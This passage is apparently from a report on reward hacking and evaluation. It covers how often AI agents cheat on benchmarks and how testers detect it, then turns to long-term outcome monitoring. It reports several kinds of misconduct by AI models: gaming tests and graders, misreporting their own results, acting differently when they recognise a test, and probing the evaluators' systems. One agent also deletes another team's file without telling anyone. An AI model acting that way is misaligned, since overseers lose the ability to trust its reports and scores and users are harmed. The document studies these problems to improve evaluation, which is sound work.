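The number of possible exploits also grows quickly with the length of a task. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each step, a five-step task allows 100,000 sequences of actions and a ten-step task allows ten billion. Giving the agent more tools adds choices at every step. A tester who covers short tasks well may therefore cover only a tiny fraction of the sequences in a long one.

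In a related result, Thaman found that exploits became more common when the benchmark linked steps into longer chains, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent cannot verify beforehand that honest work will pass. Beyond five steps, the rate levelled off or fell slightly.

Harder tasks also led to more exploits, even when the available loopholes stayed the same. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the easier ones. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, and OpenAI o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase for Opus is too small to be reliable by itself, but none of the 13 models used fewer exploits on the harder tasks. Testers who try only the easy version of an environment may underestimate how often a learner will cheat in the hard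 one.

### Who decides what counts as a hack?

More computing power would help testers find strange solutions, but not decide which ones are wrong. For example, a coding agent might fix a bug by removing an obscure feature. An attacking model can discover this solution and confirm that it passes the tests. Whether the fix is acceptable depends on whether the project's owners wanted to keep the feature, and they may never have written that down.

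This is a problem for any plan to improve an attacking model and a defending model by having them compete. The idea resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network can always learn from real photographs, but a grader has no similar supply of correct verdicts, and searching for exploits only produces more cases that need them. The learner gets a new score every time it attempts a task, while the grader's knowledge of what people want comes ultimately from a limited number of human judgements.

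If the defending model guesses, it may treat any unusual solution as a hack and reject legitimate work. The two models could also overlook the same requirement. The attacker would then find nothing for the defender to repair, and the environment would look secure.

The main reply is that checking work may stay easier than doing it. A reviewer who could not write a compiler can still see that a table of memorised test inputs is not one. A single human judgement can also apply to many cases, since a grader that has learned why copying a published fix is wrong should detect the same kind of copying in other projects. If graders generalise from human judgements as well as learners generalise from rewards, they might keep up with the learners despite having far less information.

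Many serious failures are unambiguous. People could see that OpenAI's models should not have attacked Hugging Face without a subtle account of human values, and better monitoring would have helped more there than a better definition of the goal. For the near future, testers can probably achieve a great deal with judgements that people already agree on.

The reply is strongest when the evidence is in the code or the record of the agent's actions, and weaker for work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as a treatment plan or a business forecast. If a forecast is already known to be bad, a tester can show that it would satisfy the rubric. Otherwise, someone has to wait and compare the forecast with what happened.

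## How far can a clean test result be believed?

Once a model is finished, testers can give it ordinary tasks that it could cheat on and count how often it does. Unlike a hack agent, the model isn't told to look for exploits. A low count is some evidence that the model rarely cheats. But the count may also be low because the testers overlooked the cheating, offered only opportunities to cheat that this model doesn't take, or used a test that the model recognised.

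### Tasks with no honest solution

One way to catch cheating is to set a task that nobody can complete honestly, so any pass must come from an exploit. According to NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models of the time cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Testers can also look for false claims of success. In a test that OpenAI describes in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an agent receives a bug report it cannot resolve. The testers check whether it submits a change anyway and claims to have fixed the bug.

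*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model was supposed to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. It kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

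Cheating is easy to recognise on impossible tasks, but how often a model cheats on them is a poor guide to how it treats tasks it can solve. One model might cheat only when honest work has failed. Another might report honestly that a task is impossible, yet take shortcuts on long, tedious tasks.

### Planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts loopholes into tasks that a model can also complete honestly. Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, uses text games such as Wordle and Battleship, and with each game it gives the model a simulated file system where it can list, read, write and decrypt files. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, a fixed rule can flag any use of one, and nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

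Single-player games have two kinds of loophole: a hidden file containing the answer, and a bug in the game's source code, which the model can read. In two-player games, the model may find a file that reveals its opponent's instructions, or a file it can write to in order to manipulate its opponent. The software adds the contents of this latter file to what the opponent sees.

The researchers tested 12 models in sessions of three games. For six of those models, the table gives the share of sessions in which the model used a given loophole at least once.

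| Model | Read the hidden answer | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Edited the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 mini never exploited three of the four loopholes, but it exploited the fourth, the bug, in 40% of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of all 12 models for exploiting the bug and by far the highest for editing the opponent's input. A tester who had tried only one kind of loophole could have reached very different conclusions about these models depending on which one they chose.

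The length and difficulty of the test also affected how much hacking it revealed. Most models hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. In a separate experiment, five models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. Two never hacked. The other three often needed several games to find the answer file, so a one-game test would have missed much of their hacking. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again.

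The automatic flagging rule counts any reading of the hidden answer as a hack, even if the model opened the file while exploring and never used the answer. It also misses any exploit the researchers did not plant. A capable model may also find it suspicious that a word game comes with a file system containing the answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses part of this problem by planting loopholes in realistic terminal and coding tasks.

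### Reading the transcripts

Testers can also review the full record of what a model did, which works for any task and can reveal exploits nobody planned. AISI uses a language model to monitor these records for actions that break the rules or go outside the task's scope in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. AISI still treats the results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

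In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting hacks on programming problems: a language-model judge, hidden tests, and a check for edits to the test files. They verified the results against human review. The judge was highly effective when the hacking was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little.

A less thorough review can make cheating look rare. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and that another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. He then ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and had all 1,518 transcripts audited individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The earlier audits covered different attempts, and NIST's figure also counted failed attempts, so closer reading is probably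 not the only reason his figure is higher.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable either. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Models often cheated without mentioning it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

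### What cheating does to ability scores

Undetected cheating also makes a model look more capable than it is. In Kouremetis's baseline test, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times.

Software benchmarks have the same problem. According to Rogero, in June 2026 Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from retrieving a known solution. The model may have been able to solve some of those tasks by itself, but its score isn't evidence of that.

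The uncertainty was even greater when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software, and its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

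| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but discards data from several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a reliable measure of Sol's ability.

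The long estimates had another weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure, whether or not the model cheats.

NIST adds that cheating makes comparisons between models unfair. If two models are equally capable and only one copies answers, the one that copies scores higher. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions would select for cheating.

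### How often current models cheat

AISI and Gray Swan, an AI security company, published two of the larger comparisons in 2026. AISI shows its rates for individual models in a chart, and *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a news report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives them as numbers. Gray Swan's results come from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

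| Tester and date | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

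The two tests are too different to show that OpenAI's models improved between July and December. AISI counted attempts to cheat, including failed ones, in 475 runs per model on tasks that require hacking. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios in 11 environments, mostly everyday work for an agent, and repeated each variant five times. It counted tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

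The differences between models within each test are more informative. With 475 runs, chance could move each of AISI's figures by about 3 percentage points in either direction, and by more if runs on the same task tend to have similar results. So the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may not be. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and suspects that training methods matter more.

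On Gray Swan's test, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking near the top is less certain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the two Claude models that tied on Gray Swan's benchmark, differed on HoneyBench, a set of tests with planted temptations that was still in development. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. Fable's rate was close to zero in almost every environment.

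### When the model knows it is a test

A test by peralice casts doubt on whether Fable 5.2's low rate reflects real progress. In one environment where the model did cheat, peralice added a first line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

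The line might have worked simply as a reminder to behave, much as an instruction not to cheat would, but the newer model responded to it strongly and the older one did not. If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without a label, its test score will be closer to the lower figure, while people using it for real work may get the higher one. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

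Some other findings are reasons to read the low rate cautiously. Fable misreported the numbers in its own code in some attempts, which HoneyBench's grader marked as cheating. At first, peralice took these for false alarms because the model's explanations were convincing. Fable also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. In both respects it seemed about as dishonest as Opus 5.5, and was better only at avoiding obvious bait.

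Knowing they are being tested usually makes models behave better. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, planted temptations in four real software projects and used prompts to give models goals that conflicted with their developers' wishes. Models that recognised the test usually behaved well, but some gave in to the temptations anyway. On tests of ability, awareness can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

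Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in its own audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its words. In November 2026 it reported that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

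Models can become more aware that they are being tested without anyone training them to. During one stage of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more often about graders and monitoring in general on tests of ability.

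Later safety training may remove a model's remarks about oversight without removing its habit of thinking about it. In an OpenAI test that gives the model a reason to falsify a log, falsification and other misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of this stage and release, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing that reasoning down. METR has a similar worry, The Decoder reports. Sol's misconduct was easy to see, but if visible misconduct suddenly dropped in future models, they might have learned to evade detection.

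### Changing what the model believes about its grader

To tell a reward-seeking model from one that cares about the task, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed the grader wanted.

The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same task. The first copy should behave more honestly if the model follows its developers, and the second should if it follows the grader. The size of the difference shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the grader's supposed preferences.

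Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or taken them for a trap. In some trials with such prompts, models did identify the conflict between grader and user as a test and picked the answer they thought an evaluator would want.

In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The researchers ran this task on two versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, with about 300 attempts for each figure.

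| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested with only the honest grader would have seen the later copy break a promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier version, and might have concluded that training had made the model more honest. Comparing results across graders shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

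Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it is less likely that the later model had simply become better at absorbing documents. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

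These o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises than the same model did before training on them. The method requires training the model, which outside testers can seldom do with the leading commercial systems.

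### What zero exploits in 300 attempts means

If exploits occur in 1% of attempts, the chance of finding none in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so testers who find no exploits in 300 attempts can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

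Even a 1% rate could mean up to 10,000 exploits for a company that gives the model a million similar tasks. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 12 repetitions of 25 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the testers have only 25 independent observations and the limit rises to about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every exploit. If it catches only half, a clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

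More attempts reduce the statistical uncertainty but cannot cover conditions the test left out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testers who studied only agents without cheating neighbours would estimate the rate at 2%, however many they tested. If one agent in five had a cheating neighbour in practice, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 44% = 10.4%.

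Catching a teammate's cheat did not remove its influence either, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect also carried over to a different problem, where agents could not see any teammates' work. On that problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

### What a clean result establishes

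A clean result can rule out frequent cheating under the conditions tested if the model had a real opportunity to cheat. Testers can check this by telling another copy of the same model to use the exploit. If the copy fails, the original result may show only that the exploit was too difficult. If it succeeds, and the original model did not use the exploit in 300 ordinary attempts, the developer has good evidence that cheating is uncommon for that kind of task and prompt.

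Clean results are also useful for comparing versions of a model. If a new version passes a test on which the old one often cheated, the developer can investigate whether the model became more honest or better at spotting tests. An easy first check is to run the same tasks with and without a line identifying them as a benchmark. Similar cheating rates would suggest that the line makes little difference, though the model might have recognised the test in both cases.

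A clean test result is most relevant to users when the tasks resemble their own work. A company that plans to run teams of agents for hours should test them that way, with the same tools and permissions, and include some tasks that are too hard for the agents. It could draw the tasks from its own past work, which would be harder to recognize as a test than a word game with the answer in a hidden file. Studies of real user sessions can show whether the model behaves the same way when nobody has planted an opportunity to cheat.

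## How are real outcomes measured apart from the objective?

Even a realistic test covers only the situations that testers thought to create, so designers also need to monitor outcomes in real use. They choose an outcome that is closer to the intended goal than the proxy is and treat it as a held-out measure, meaning they don't use it to train the system or to choose between versions of it.

A company that trains a coding agent to pass tests could also record how often developers have to repair the agent's code in the three months after they accept it. If test scores rise while the repair rate stays flat, the higher scores probably aren't helping users much. If the repair rate rises too, the agent may have learned to exploit the tests. Either result could have a harmless cause, such as users giving the agent harder work, so the company still has to investigate.

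Like the test score, the repair rate is only a proxy for code quality. Code may need few repairs because it is good or because nobody runs it. But the model was not trained on the repair rate, so it has had no opportunity to learn to exploit the difference between a low repair rate and good code.

### Ways to observe an outcome

Delayed follow-up means checking work again once its effects have had time to appear. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code that AI agents and people had added to 182 public software projects over about a year. They checked whether a later change had altered or removed each line, then classified the purpose of that change. Developers changed the agents' code about as often as human code, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to the agents' code at a 46% higher rate. Companies often use counts of accepted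 contributions to show how productive their agents are, but those counts would not have revealed this difference.

Random expert audits cover work that nobody complained about, which matters because complaints mostly concern failures that are easy to see. Audits can also check an automatic classifier. In Xia and Miller's study, one of the two researchers labelled 100 random changes by hand, and the labels agreed closely with the classifier's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a larger check with 618 human labels. Language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but keyword rules did much worse. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the classifier, so the 46% figure is less secure than the overall comparison.

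Surveys can measure outcomes that logs don't record, such as whether advice turned out to be useful. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Timing also matters, because someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation can only say how helpful it seemed.

A holdout is a comparison group of randomly chosen users who go without a change for months or years. Because the users are chosen at random, a lasting difference between them and other users is probably due to the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on such experiments with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. In one case, Facebook removed some quality checks from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. These users were more active after one month but less active after two years. The experts thought such reversals were rare,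 though changes in the size of an effect were common. At Pinterest, a notification badge at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

Secondary measures can also block a release. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses for experiments comparing two versions of its product. A change meant to increase music listening might be released only if podcast listening doesn't fall by more than a set margin and app crashes don't become more common. Spotify also checks that the experiment was sound, for instance that the two groups have the expected sizes.

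A strict veto could stop many worthwhile changes. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that improve a recommender system, uses a graded rule instead. Severe deterioration blocks a change, moderate deterioration sends it to a person for review, and some measures are only monitored. Any measure that can stop a release affects which versions are released, so it is no longer fully held out.

### How many sessions does a comparison need?

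Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its agent fails in 2% of sessions, when the old version fails in 1%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

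n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. With rates of 2% and 1%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 sessions per group. The company would expect about 46 failures in one group and 23 in the other.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Sessions needed per group |
|---|---|
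| 4% and 2% | 1,100 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 2% and 1.8% | 73,000 |

Measuring a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many sessions. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each session, telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 1,150 hours of work, and telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes almost 12,000. Companies can check this many sessions more easily when a program can record the outcome, such as whether an accepted edit is still in the code a month later.

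Sessions with the same user or project tend to turn out alike, as do repeated runs of one test scenario, so the true requirement may be higher. This similarity strongly affected the results when Rahman and colleagues compared human code with code from Devin, a coding agent that works largely unsupervised. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code, but only 3 did once they allowed for similarities within each project.

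Requiring a change to pass several checks also raises the number of sessions needed. If three independent checks each have an 80% chance of confirming a good change, all three will confirm it only 51% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore adjust the power of the individual tests so that the final decision is as reliable as intended, which generally means including more users.

Real outcomes can also take a long time to measure, and a larger sample doesn't shorten the wait. At its fastest pace of one version every five hours, Cursor could replace its coding model more than 400 times before it had a three-month outcome for the first version.

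### Short-term stand-ins for slow outcomes

Economists have a method for estimating slow outcomes early. The surrogate index, which Susan Athey and colleagues developed, combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term one. An online service that cares about whether people are still using it after six months could proceed as follows:

1. Use records of past users to fit a model that predicts six-month use from behaviour in the first week.
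2. Run a one-week experiment with the new version and the old one.
3. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. The groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The short-term measures must capture every way the change affects the long-term outcome, an assumption called surrogacy. The relationship between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older records.

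Hidden causes can also bias the model. People with plenty of free time may use a service heavily in their first week and also stay longer, so the model might attribute their staying to the heavy use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index will then overestimate long-term effects. The index can even get the direction of an effect wrong, with short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

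The method has worked well in practice. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index matched the effect on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. A policy designed to directly maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 Netflix experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have agreed with decisions made after two months 95% of the time. But two months is fairly short, and people had designed those changes to improve the product, whereas a learning system that gets its reward from the index will search for any behaviour that raises it.

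One workshop participant gave an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose people who use a service on day 7 are more likely to be using it on day 60. A team could raise day-7 use by sending a notification every seven days, but the extra visits would not predict day-60 use as the earlier ones did.

Suppose half of all users return on day 7, and 60% of them are active on day 60, as are 20% of the others. Then 40% of all users are active on day 60. If notifications raise the share returning on day 7 from 50% to 60%, the index predicts that 44% will be active on day 60. But if the extra visitors are no more likely to stay than before, the true figure remains 40%. If the notifications also annoy the users who would have returned anyway, so that only 55% of them stay, it falls to 37.5%. A learner rewarded on the index would keep sending notifications in both cases, because the index would still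 be 44%.

The workshop participants concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Even a few such experiments can show whether an index still predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict. They are burdensome to run, because engineers have to maintain two versions of the product and some users have to go without improvements. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that start badly, so they have less evidence about how well an index predicts harm.

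### Acting on a measure without spoiling it

An outcome measure is most informative while nobody optimises it, but it is useful only if someone acts on the results. Acting on them can make the measure less informative, and how much depends on the kind of action.

| Use of the measure | How it influences the learner | Pressure on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Every score adjusts the learner's behaviour | Strong and continuous |
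| Selection | Developers keep the versions that score well | Grows with the number of versions compared |
| Diagnosis | People investigate bad results and revise the specification | Weak, unless they keep revising until the figure looks good |

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference between training and selection. In its example, 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If the developer trains 1,000 models using methods chosen at random, 90 of the 100 well-behaved models will pass, and so will 90 of the 900 others. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being well-behaved.

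Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing the test, and a bad model needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change and leave the rest of the bad behaviour unchanged. A pass then provides almost no evidence, so the chance that the model is good stays near 10%.

The example favours selection because it assumes a good test and methods chosen at random. If 1% of methods worked and good models were twice as likely to pass as bad ones, selection would raise the chance of a good model to only about 2%. Real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which optimises against the measure more strongly than random choice would. A commenter adds that the methods may all succeed or fail together, which would make trying another one less useful than the calculation implies.

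On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, both selection and training can raise a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models there before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would typically score about two standard errors above its true quality. New votes on the chosen version would remove that advantage. Training had a larger effect. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect answers people really prefer, but the Arena could no longer serve as an independent check on that model.

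Using a measure only for diagnosis puts the least optimization pressure on it, because the learner never receives the score. If an outcome gets worse, engineers read the affected sessions, work out the cause and correct the reward or the tests. But they can still overuse the measure by trying one correction after another until it improves, because they are then selecting corrections by their score.

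Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied this problem for data that analysts set aside to check their results. Each look at the data influences what the analyst tries next, so later results can fit the accidents of that sample. Their method, Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. If a result on the training data also holds on the reserved data, the analyst learns only that it does. If it doesn't, the analyst receives the reserved-data result with random noise added. The reserved data is guaranteed to stay reliable for a very large number of checks, as long as the number of failed checks stays within a limit.

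Engineers have an easier remedy for a deployed system, because they can test each correction on new sessions as they arrive. Neither remedy helps if the measure itself is flawed. For example, if flattery raises survey ratings, it will raise them in next month's survey too.

Some outcomes may still be worth training on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others for evaluation, and that developers can measure alignment only with those they have not trained on. For a coding agent, the company could train on users' immediate reactions and reserve the three-month repair rate for evaluation. The two measures have different weaknesses, so behaviour that pleases users would not automatically lower the repair rate.

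### When the outcome becomes the objective

The Qwen Team has trained on users' reactions. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the team collected 125,528 conversations in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. A language model read each user reply for signs of approval or dissatisfaction and had to quote the words that supported its label. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users seldom praise an assistant that has done its job and usually move on to the next request.

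The team then trained a model by raising the probability of responses that users had liked and lowering the probability of those they had disliked, relative to the model's starting version. The model learned to imitate responses that had drawn a neutral reaction. Compared with imitating all the conversations, this method raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on a public coding benchmark and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal one.

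In a simpler version of the method, ignoring every response that had drawn a complaint lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those responses slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%, apparently because they could still contain plenty of good programming.

The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on the reactions because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit the reward model's errors. Learning from a fixed set of past conversations is safer in this respect, since the coding model can't try out new behaviour on the judge. If the team repeats the process with fresh conversations, as it hopes to, training will favour any behaviour that makes users less likely to complain, whether or not the work is better. The benchmarks provide some independent evidence that the model improved, but they don't show whether users were better off, and the complaint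 rate alone can no longer show that either.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training relies on feedback that comes too early. Their chatbot advised customers who were choosing between three products. It could see every product's features, but customers had to ask about them. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 got 0.8.

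When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had it when none did.

In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated result before rating the conversation. The customer decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising the customer's hopes can't improve the simulated result. In training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator.

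Liang and colleagues then tested the two chatbots with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of each conversation would have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots. The problem showed up in the true utility, which the researchers calculated from the product details and never used as a reward.

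RLHS improves the objective, but the objective is still a proxy. A simulation that checks resolution and price does not measure whether the television breaks after a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture the consequences of more complicated decisions. Developers would still need to follow up some real cases of medical or financial advice, where results depend on many later events.

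### What outcome monitoring costs

People have to experience an outcome before anyone can measure it. In the comparison between failure rates of 2% and 1%, about 46 users of the worse version would have a failed session before the company had enough data. That may be acceptable if a failure means a clumsy edit, but not if it means a dangerous dose of medicine. Releasing a version to a small group first limits how many people it can harm, but it also slows the collection of evidence.

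Working out why an outcome changed can be harder than noticing the change. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis, each with defensible choices about how to track a line of code, what to count as a change and which projects to compare. For agents that people supervised closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, these choices affected the size of the difference from human code but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, the conclusion depended on the choices. A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by randomly assigning users to different versions of its product and choosing its method of analysis before it sees the results.

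Other failures go unrecorded because users don't notice them. Someone who never learns that a cheaper product would have done the job has no reason to complain. Half of the conversations in the Qwen Team's data ended within three rounds, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Experts can find some of these failures by auditing sessions where users gave no feedback.

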